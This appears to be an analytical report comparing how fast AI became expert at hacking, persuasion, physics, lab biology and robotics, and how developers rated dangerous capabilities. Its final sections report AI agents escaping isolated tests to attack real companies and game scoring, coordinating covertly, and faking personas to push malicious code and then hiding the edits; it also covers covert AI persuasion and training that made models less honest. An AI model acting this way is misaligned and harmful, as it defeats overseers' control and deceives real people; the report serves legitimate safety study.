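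In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but Claude's effect was clearly larger.

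These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among the people who responded again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

### Skill without a cheap check

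This is stronger evidence of superhuman skill than anyone has published for hacking. Most of the debaters' conversations took place around November 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of only 16 minutes on AISI's hacking exercises. The evidence suggests that AI became superhuman at persuasion before hacking, if "superhuman" means beating the best available experts at one well-defined task.

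An automatic check therefore isn't necessary for AI to surpass experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told general models to persuade by providing information, and did not report training any of them to persuade. As with Mythos Preview's hacking, the skill seems to have been largely a by-product of general training, but persuasion itself had no easy automatic check.

Human feedback did play some part. The researchers chose the instruction because it had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a set of experiments with 76,977 people. In those experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. AI companies also train their models on human preferences, which may reward answers that sound convincing.

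One reason AI could pass the experts at persuasion without much practice is that people differ less in persuasion than in hacking. Coached champions moved opinion only 5 points further than random members of the public did, so a model that could instantly write long, relevant answers needed relatively little more skill to pass them. In hacking, RAND's novices almost never solved the harder exercises, even with a chatbot's help.

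This result weakens premise 5 more than premise 4. Persuasion does lack an easy and accurate check, but the models' speed and the narrow range of human skill seem to have mattered more.

Wei's law could still explain how quickly a skill improves after that. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the best models of 2025 would be only about 3 points more persuasive. Hacking horizons have grown much faster than that, but persuasion might improve slowly because people's minds are hard to change rather than because good feedback is lacking.

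### Training on predicted reactions

One defense of the link between checks and skill is that persuasion has automatic checks too. A trainer can collect human reactions once, train a model to predict them, and use the predictions as a reward.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried something close to this in their 2025 experiments. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor chose one. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

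The predictor added only about 0.6 points to the leading companies' models. Like extra practice at hacking, it helped weak models more than strong ones. The developer's ordinary training mattered more for these models, since a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024. But the predictor only selected among the model's replies. Using it to train the model with reinforcement learning might have achieved more, or taught the model to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Even selecting replies made the open models' claims slightly less accurate.

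A company with a large platform can collect human reactions without running experiments. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) used Meta's records of ads that differed only in their text to train a reward model that predicts which text will get more clicks. It then used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, AdLlama, to write text that the reward model scored highly.

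In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, those using AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view than those using a model trained to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers usually want purchases, but these were too rare to give a clear signal, so the researchers used clicks instead. They also had to penalize length because the model tended to write too much. Clicking on an advertisement is a much smaller step than changing one's political views, but the experiment shows that reinforcement learning on recorded human reactions can work outside the laboratory.

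### Simulated people as a verifier

Trainers can avoid human participants by having one model persuade another. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model improved through reinforcement learning with another model as its listener. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a reward for each turn of a conversation, based on how far the simulated listener's belief has moved. This reward gives partial credit, which most hacking checks do not. In both papers, the persuader also improved with listener models it had not trained against.

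Models are poor substitutes for human judges, though. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people mark the arguments that changed their minds. Only one reply in each pair had succeeded. Eight models judged the replies one at a time and were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They favored replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post, whereas people were more often persuaded by something new.

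The models agreed with one another much more than they did with people. A persuader that succeeds with several listener models may therefore have learned what convinces models, so the transfer in the two training experiments is weak evidence that it would convince people. Training could also exploit errors that the models share.

One test with real people is encouraging. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small models to write sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities chose between two pitches for the same product, and the model learned from the one most of them preferred. A Llama model trained this way beat its original version in about 56% of simulated comparisons, and real people preferred its pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, also 56%. A second model barely improved at selling even in simulation.

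The training also made the models less honest. A model could earn the reward by misleading a customer as easily as by describing the product well. El and Zou measured misleading or harmful content in sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and found that it increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

Better simulations might help. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated person with a network of linked beliefs that a program updates after each message. The simulated person scored 81 out of 100 for behaving like a human, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary simulated listeners. However, an AI model assigned these scores, so they may partly reflect how AI models represent people.

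Persuasion has automatic checks, but they are much less accurate than checking for the flag in a capture-the-flag hacking exercise. They have produced modest gains and don't seem to have been necessary for making the most persuasive models.

### One conversation and a whole population

A defender of the argument could also object that winning a conversation differs from changing what a population believes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 people who used a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, some got a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

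Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. On a broader measure, the effect was statistically significant but only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

Part of the reason was that the subject often didn't come up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. Even then, 40% never encountered it. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who did, the effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot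 as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

For the experiment, the researchers chose a subject on which they expected opinions to be easy to change and paid people to use the chatbot, which should have helped the AI. But they also kept the covert arguments restrained and did not train the models to persuade. A company that used more overt arguments and trained its models to persuade might have a larger effect, but would be easier to catch.

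Cost matters as well as skill. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes judging dangerous persuasion by its effect per dollar, such as the number of votes changed. The canvassers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour, so an AI that matched them would be far cheaper. But a campaign also has to get people to start the conversation and stay in it, and AI may not make that cheaper.

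No one has shown that AI is superhuman at mass persuasion or at a whole hacking operation. Hacking seems closer to that level, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy, while the covert chatbot barely changed anyone's mind.

Premise 4 is also strongest for mass persuasion. Velez and colleagues needed eight weeks and 2,566 completed surveys to estimate the covert effect once, with a standard error about half the size of the estimate. No trainer could use such a slow and noisy result to score millions of attempts. But a faster check might not help much if the main obstacle is that people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. A vulnerable server on the internet will respond to anyone who connects to it, so a hacker doesn't face this obstacle unless the break-in depends on deceiving an employee.

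## Compared with laboratory science and robotics

A trainer has to wait for people to react before checking an attempt at persuasion. In laboratory science and robotics, the trainer has to wait for cells to grow or machines to move, so premise 4 should be strongest here.

OpenAI writes that AI's progress in science has been most visible in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, where people can check ideas rigorously without physical experiments. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) similarly contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative.

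### Calculations in theoretical physics

Theoretical physics is a useful test because a computer can check some of its work but not all of it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists. Each has an answer that is easy to verify but hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem was to work out the four-dimensional equivalent of a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions. A physicist who co-wrote the original paper needed about a day to solve it. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern AI agents, only a few other experts could have solved it, and that they would have needed several days.

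GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the internet and run programs, at an average cost of under $3. Without the internet it solved 46, as did Claude Opus 5.5, so the models seem to have memorized much of the physics literature. Each model attempted the problems only once, and Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 89%. Astra at first appeared to have made several more mistakes, but when the specialists checked again, they found that the errors were in their own solutions.

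Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations. But before calculating anything, a physicist has to build a theory, decide which questions are worth asking and turn one of them into something that can be calculated. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are poor at these earlier steps. When asked for new problems, agents concentrate on details that people find uninteresting, and when a problem is too hard, they are bad at switching to an easier one that is just as interesting. By October 2026 agents had solved important open problems in mathematics but had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

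As Wei's law predicts, the same models, with the same knowledge of physics, are nearly perfect at the part a program can check and weak at the part it can't. However, the evidence of weakness consists of physicists' impressions, which Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify.

The difference is that companies lack a reliable way to score the results of physics research, not that attempts cost too much. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, reports that GPT-6 Astra's attempts at its highest setting took 1.7 hours and cost $27 on average, so a company could afford thousands of them.

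### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology requires physical work as well as judgment. A chatbot can't do the physical work, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much its advice helped people who could. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them the internet alone and the other half the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy.

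Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. Reliably detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate would have taken about 320 people in each group. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. AI probably helped a little, but much less than one would expect from its test scores. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

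The novices may have lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing the work by hand, but that can't be the whole explanation. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' conversations for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Both groups of novices rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

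In RAND's hacking experiment, chatbots didn't significantly help beginners either. Within months, though, an AI agent could do the hacking tasks itself. A better model couldn't take over laboratory work in the same way without a robot.

### What newer models have added

Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models gave more accurate advice, and that a 2026 model chose the right materials and method in a case where a 2025 model had chosen the wrong ones. Their analysis covers only the advice, so it can't show how many novices would now finish.

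AI already makes a large difference on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts.

Models can also learn from experiments that people carry out. In a project with the biosecurity startup Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 use several rounds of laboratory tests to improve a standard procedure for copying DNA. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) describes experiments in which language models repeatedly chose which genes to test next. Every model did worse without the results of earlier rounds, so the models were using them. A system trained specifically to adapt to such results did better still, which suggests that practice with laboratory feedback helps.

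General models still struggle to choose the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records leading up to each of 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. A one-sentence hint improved their answers enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, which may not always have been the best choice. Still, as in physics, the models seem to know more than they can use without guidance.

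### More ideas than laboratories can test

Generating ideas is now far faster than testing them. *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a project in which Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. A laboratory tested 211 of them, roughly one in 1,500, and 17 bound to their target as strongly as the project required.

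Scientists report a similar imbalance. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41%. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may have overrepresented heavy users of AI.

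The effect of a bottleneck is easy to calculate. If AI speeds up a fraction f of a project by a factor of s, the project takes

(1 − f) + f/s

of its original time. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project. Doing that part 100 times as fast leaves 95.05% of the original time, a saving of less than 5%.

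This arithmetic is about how fast science moves. An AI better than any biologist at thinking of hypotheses would make the backlog longer. The survey therefore supports premise 4 by showing that tests are scarce, but it doesn't show that AI lacks scientific skill. The scarcity does affect skill indirectly, because a trainer who wanted to reward good hypotheses would have to wait for the same laboratories to test them.

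### How robots learn in simulation

A robot that practices in the real world can make only one attempt at a time, and it wears out and breaks. Trainers therefore often use a simulator, a program that calculates how the robot and its surroundings would move. Many simulated robots can practice at once, faster than real time, and crashes damage no hardware. The simulator also tracks every position and speed, so it can score each attempt exactly.

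No simulator is perfect. A robot's controller can come to depend on a feature that exists only in the simulator, such as slightly too much grip, and then fail on the real machine. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the reality gap. Hacking agents have similar trouble when they move from a simplified network to a real one.

One remedy is domain randomization, in which the trainer changes the simulated physics from one attempt to the next. If θ₀ is the measured value of some property, such as drag, the trainer uses

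θ = θ₀(1 + ε)

where ε is a random number between −r and r. With r = 0.5, drag varies from half to one and a half times its measured value. A controller that flies well under all these conditions has a good chance of coping with the real one, even if nobody has measured it exactly.

Robotics teams can also record real movements, but such recordings are scarce. Language models start with an enormous amount of text that people had already written for other reasons. People had no similar reason to record the forces their fingers apply during everyday tasks such as cooking, so robotics teams have to collect much of their data themselves.

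### Racing drones

Drone racing shows what simulation can achieve. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to fly a racing drone, using reinforcement learning in a simulator and varying most physical properties by 40% or 50%. The network controlled the motors directly, 500 times a second, while other software worked out the drone's position from one camera and its motion sensors.

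In April 2025 the drone knocked out three human world champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. In *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, DeGeurin (2026) calls this the first time an AI-controlled drone had beaten a human pilot in an international race. An earlier drone had beaten champions in 2022, but on a laboratory track.

The drone's best official time for two laps in the knockout rounds was 16.59 seconds, and the best human time was 19.14 seconds. But none of the three champions recorded a finishing time in the heat against it, and the drone didn't record one in the final either. The drone was therefore almost certainly faster, but the official results are weaker evidence of how reliably it would beat a pilot who flew cautiously and finished.

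The simulator predicted lap times well but predicted crashes poorly. In simulation, every version of the controller succeeded in about 90% of its flights. The version that won the competition's time trial finished 5 of its 7 real flights and crashed twice because violent maneuvers overloaded its motion sensor. Bahnam and colleagues explain that their simulator didn't accurately model errors in the drone's estimate of its own position.

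The skill was also narrow. The software relied on a map of the course and on gates with straight edges, whereas human pilots adapt easily to gates of other shapes. It couldn't detect other drones, and in a race between four AI drones, it flew into one and finished third.

### Table tennis and everyday objects

Table tennis is harder to simulate than an empty race track because an opponent hits the ball back with unpredictable spin. Sony AI (2026) announced that its robot Ace was the first to beat elite players in a competitive physical sport. According to Robohub, Ace learned partly through reinforcement learning and uses a camera system to measure the ball's spin in flight. Nature Asia reports that it can also return awkward shots, such as balls that bounce off the net.

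In April 2025, Sony's table tennis robot Ace won three of five matches against players who had more than ten years' experience and trained about 20 hours a week, according to heise's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*. Against professionals, it won only one of seven games. Sony has improved the robot since then, but the published results put it at about the level of a very good amateur.

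Humanoid robots are further behind. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, one kept up a 20-shot rally with the Olympic champion Ding Ning. A team leader later said that Ding had been hitting the ball in a way that would prolong the rally, according to 新京报's *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026). The robots tracked the ball using ten high-speed cameras around the table rather than onboard vision, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

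These teams also needed a lot of human labor. One recorded more than 100 hours of play by coaches and professional athletes. Another trained its robot in simulation, then adjusted it on the real machine. Some of its students wore motion-capture suits and played against the robot for six or seven hours a day, according to 北京日报's *不到一个月从“小白”到“高手” 人形机器人这样打好乒乓球* (2026).

Handling many kinds of objects in unfamiliar places is probably harder still. A simulator can treat a table tennis ball as a simple sphere, but cloth, liquids and a hand's grip on an unfamiliar object involve many small contacts that are hard to calculate. Success is also harder to score, since folding a shirt well is partly a matter of opinion. Even in a laboratory, where the objects are familiar, robots still depend on people. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a robot and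 biology instruments, while the researchers operated the bench and judged whether each criterion had been met.

### Good simulators and clear scores

Robots seem to excel mainly where a simulator is accurate and success is easy to score. Drone racing meets both conditions, and AI has beaten world champions at it. Table tennis is also easy to score but is harder to simulate, and the robot Ace lost most of its games against professionals.

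A comparison within drone racing also supports this. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that outperformed professional pilots in an arena where instruments recorded its exact position, giving its developers data they could use to tune the software. In an arena without such instruments, it was only competitive with a champion. This is weak evidence that the instruments made the difference, because the champion may have been a better pilot than the other opponents.

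The pattern could also be partly an illusion. Researchers like to enter contests, and contests need a score, so a robot that excelled at an unscored household job might attract less attention. Wei's evidence from benchmarks had the same problem.

For robotics, premise 4 is therefore too broad. A race tests success as well as a capture-the-flag exercise does, and a simulator can run that test quickly and cheaply. The conclusion also needs to be narrower. An AI-controlled drone beat world champions in April 2025, before any model had completed AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. If beating the best humans at one task is enough, AI became superhuman at a robotic skill before it became superhuman at hacking. That skill could also do harm, because fast autonomous flight has military uses, as Bahnam and colleagues note. The claim that hacking comes first is more plausible when comparing broad skills,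 such as breaking into many kinds of systems and handling many kinds of objects.

### Whether biology could get fast checks

If simulators can do this for drones, something similar might work in biology. A trainer could reward an AI for designing proteins that another model predicts will behave as intended. Each check would take seconds instead of days.

In the protein project, computer screening reduced 318,000 candidates to a number that a laboratory could test, and 8% of those met the target. That might be an excellent rate for protein design, but a model trained on such predictions would often be rewarded for designs that don't work. Drone simulators are more reliable because engineers understand the physics of flight far better than anyone understands a living cell.

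Automated laboratories could supply real results instead of predictions. Blekhman describes a startup, Capable, that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the system's six parts uses AI to design drugs. Most of the others, such as rapid synthesis and tests on cells and mice, speed up the physical work.

One round a day is slow compared with a hacking exercise, but it might be enough. Xiaomi's models made about 1,000 hacking attempts in each of 30 training steps, or about 30,000 in total. A laboratory could run that many tests in a month at 1,000 designs a day, or in about 142 days at 211 a day. The main obstacle may therefore be how many tests a laboratory can run at once, rather than how long each result takes.

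That applies only to experiments that machines can do. The Stanford researcher James Zou told Hall that automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate and that existing automated laboratories can be extremely expensive. The results are also less clear than a captured flag. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a test of how well agents interpret such data. Premise 4 will probably weaken first for simple measurements, such as whether a protein binds to a target, and much later for tests of whether a drug is safe and effective in patients.

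### Five fields side by side

Failed attempts also cause longer delays in robotics than in cyber offense, because a crashed drone needs repairs while a crashed program can restart at once. In the table, "est." marks an estimate.

| Field | Time and cost of one attempt | How many can run at once | Noise in the result | Harm of a failed trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Up to 1 hour per known bug in Yang and colleagues' tests; 15.4 hours and $168 for a whole network in AISI's | About 1,000 (est. from Xiaomi's figures) | Low: about 7% of accepted crashes came from the wrong bug, by Ding and Wu's count | None on a private copy (est.); on a live network, staff may shut the attacker out, as at CISA's Organization B |
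| Programming | Minutes to hours, up to a few dollars (est.) | Thousands (est. from Xiaomi's figures) | Moderate: an automated attacker got wrong fixes past the tests on 28.5% of tasks in a sample that Gupta and Joshi cite | None in an isolated test (est.) |
| Persuasion | 14 minutes and about £2.80 per participant (est. from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' figures) | Hundreds or thousands of paid participants (est.) | Very high: a message that is 2 points better wins about 52% of single comparisons (est.) | A participant may be misled or annoyed (est.) |
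| Wet-lab biology | 24 hours at the startup Blekhman describes; hundreds of dollars or more (est.) | Hundreds (est. from the 211 designs in 机器之心's report) | High (est.); Zitnik calls tests only partly informative | Lost time and materials; possible infection if the organism is dangerous (est.) |
| Robotics, in simulation | Seconds or less, for a fraction of a cent (est.) | Thousands (est.) | Low for lap times but high for crashes in Bahnam and colleagues' simulator | None (est.) |
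| Robotics, on a real machine | About 17 seconds per race for Bahnam and colleagues' drone, plus setup and repairs | One per robot (est.) | Low for a race or match with a clear score; high for household tasks (est.) | A damaged robot or a collision, as in Bahnam and colleagues' four-drone race |

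## From skill at hacking to actual danger

Superhuman skill at hacking does harm only if somebody, or the AI system itself, can use it against important targets before anyone has defended them. A model can practice hacking on a private copy of a program, for example, without harming anyone. Premise 6, that the skill is dangerous once an AI system has it, omits this condition.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats a skill in any field as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". People would still need centrifuges to act on a model's explanation of uranium enrichment, or an audience for the good propaganda it writes. Hacking requires less beyond the skill itself, because a whole operation can take place online.

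### When models reached the developers' thresholds

AI companies formally judge how dangerous a model is when they decide whether it has reached a capability threshold, the level of skill at which company policy requires stronger safeguards. Models reached the lower threshold for biology before the lower threshold for hacking. One might expect the opposite order if AI had become dangerous at hacking first.

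| Date | Model | Field | Developer's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Biology and other mass-casualty weapons | Stronger safeguards, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry | High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Hacking | High, as a precaution |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Biology and chemistry | Could help with known weapons; below the threshold for new ones |
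| September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Hacking | Critical |
| September 22, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Biology and chemistry | Same as Mythos 5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Biology and chemistry | Still below the threshold for new weapons |

The first three rows reflect caution more than measured skill, since their dates show when each company could no longer rule the danger out. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards when it adopted them. The full report from that May, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), presents the step as preparation for models that were increasingly likely to reach the threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological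 harm. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) reports the same lack of definitive evidence about hacking.

OpenAI's models reached its High level in biology between six and seven months before they reached it in hacking. In between, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max High for biology but not for hacking, and predicted in the *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max system card* that models would soon cross the hacking threshold. The models' hacking rating then rose from High to Critical in less than seven months. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

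### Why biology came first at the lower level

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for hacking if it removes the bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. That takes a capable agent, whereas a knowledgeable chatbot could reach the High threshold for biology, which concerns whether a model can help a novice.

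AI was already helping people write biological plans in 2025. In one study that CSIS describes, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus when they used a leading model rather than the internet alone. But writing a procedure is much easier than carrying it out, and the laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from the models of that time.

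The companies also weigh how bad an attack would be. Anthropic's policy singles out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the most dangerous categories. Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever

p × H > L

where p is the chance that a model makes an attack possible, H is the harm the attack would do and L is the most expected harm the company will accept. If the worst biological attack would do 100 times as much harm as the worst cyberattack, a 1% chance of the first would justify the same response as certainty of the second. The companies don't publish calculations like this, but any policy that considers severity will tend to work this way.

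Anthropic left hacking out of the core threats in its August 2026 risk report. In his piece *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this odd, though he understood the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough by itself.

So the order of the High ratings is poor evidence about which skill AI developed first. It is better evidence about premise 6, because OpenAI and Anthropic both considered modest help with biology worth guarding against before they thought the same about hacking.

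### New weapons and new attacks

Models reached the higher level in hacking first, but the wording of the thresholds matters here too. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its assessment of Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

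Mythos 5 came close to CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold for biology. In June 2026 Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic then changed the threshold, and the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) list the change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, CB-2 used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Read literally, the old wording might have covered Mythos 5. If so, Mythos 5 would have reached the higher threshold for biology three months before Astra reached OpenAI's for hacking.

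Anthropic's later judgments were less close. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and several of the same disqualifying weaknesses. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task with Mythos 5.2's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited barely relevant papers and overestimated how new its ideas were.

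Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2. He also wanted to know what score would have put it above CB-2, and doubted that this kind of test would catch a sudden leap in advance.

This evidence is more informative than the ratings. Mythos 5.2 saved experts weeks of work on plans that graders considered mostly infeasible, but Astra wrote exploits that worked and, on Zero Energy, found routes that AISI had not planted. AI can already help experts produce new biology. In a project CSIS describes, researchers used specialized models to generate thousands of genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses. That project required a laboratory and a team of specialists, whereas Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox without either.

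### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organizations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. The group got into a small number of its targets before Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts.

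The AI was far from superhuman. It sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have discovered secrets that were already public, and the group relied mainly on common hacking tools. The AI was evidently still useful enough to a state-backed group that already knew what it wanted to steal, because it could work on many targets at once.

People are trying to misuse AI in biology too. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

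### Agents that attacked without being asked

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. They were taking the exploit-writing test ExploitGym in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the agents used a zero-day to reach the internet, gained wider permissions, moved from system to system and entered Hugging Face's working infrastructure, where they got information that helped them cheat.

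METR investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI had a warning sign weeks earlier. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, agents accidentally given impossible tasks had used shared systems to coordinate exploits. OpenAI discovered this after the activity caused an outage. It fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but the agents rebuilt their communication channel within days.

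In this case AI agents carried out most stages of an attack on a real company, which also supports premise 3. But the system they escaped from was badly guarded. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tests AI models' hacking ability, told ChinaTalk that better isolation and ordinary monitoring would have stopped this and similar incidents at other companies. Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

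The most skilled model isn't necessarily the most likely to attack. OpenAI tested this with a setup similar to the one it used for GPT-6 Cyber, placing off-limits targets around very hard ExploitGym tasks. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests. Astra, which is better at hacking, never tried. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a known incident, so it may be weaker evidence of how Astra would respond to temptations nobody has thought of.

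Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking challenge. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

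In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of the actions, but it warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the attempt from succeeding.

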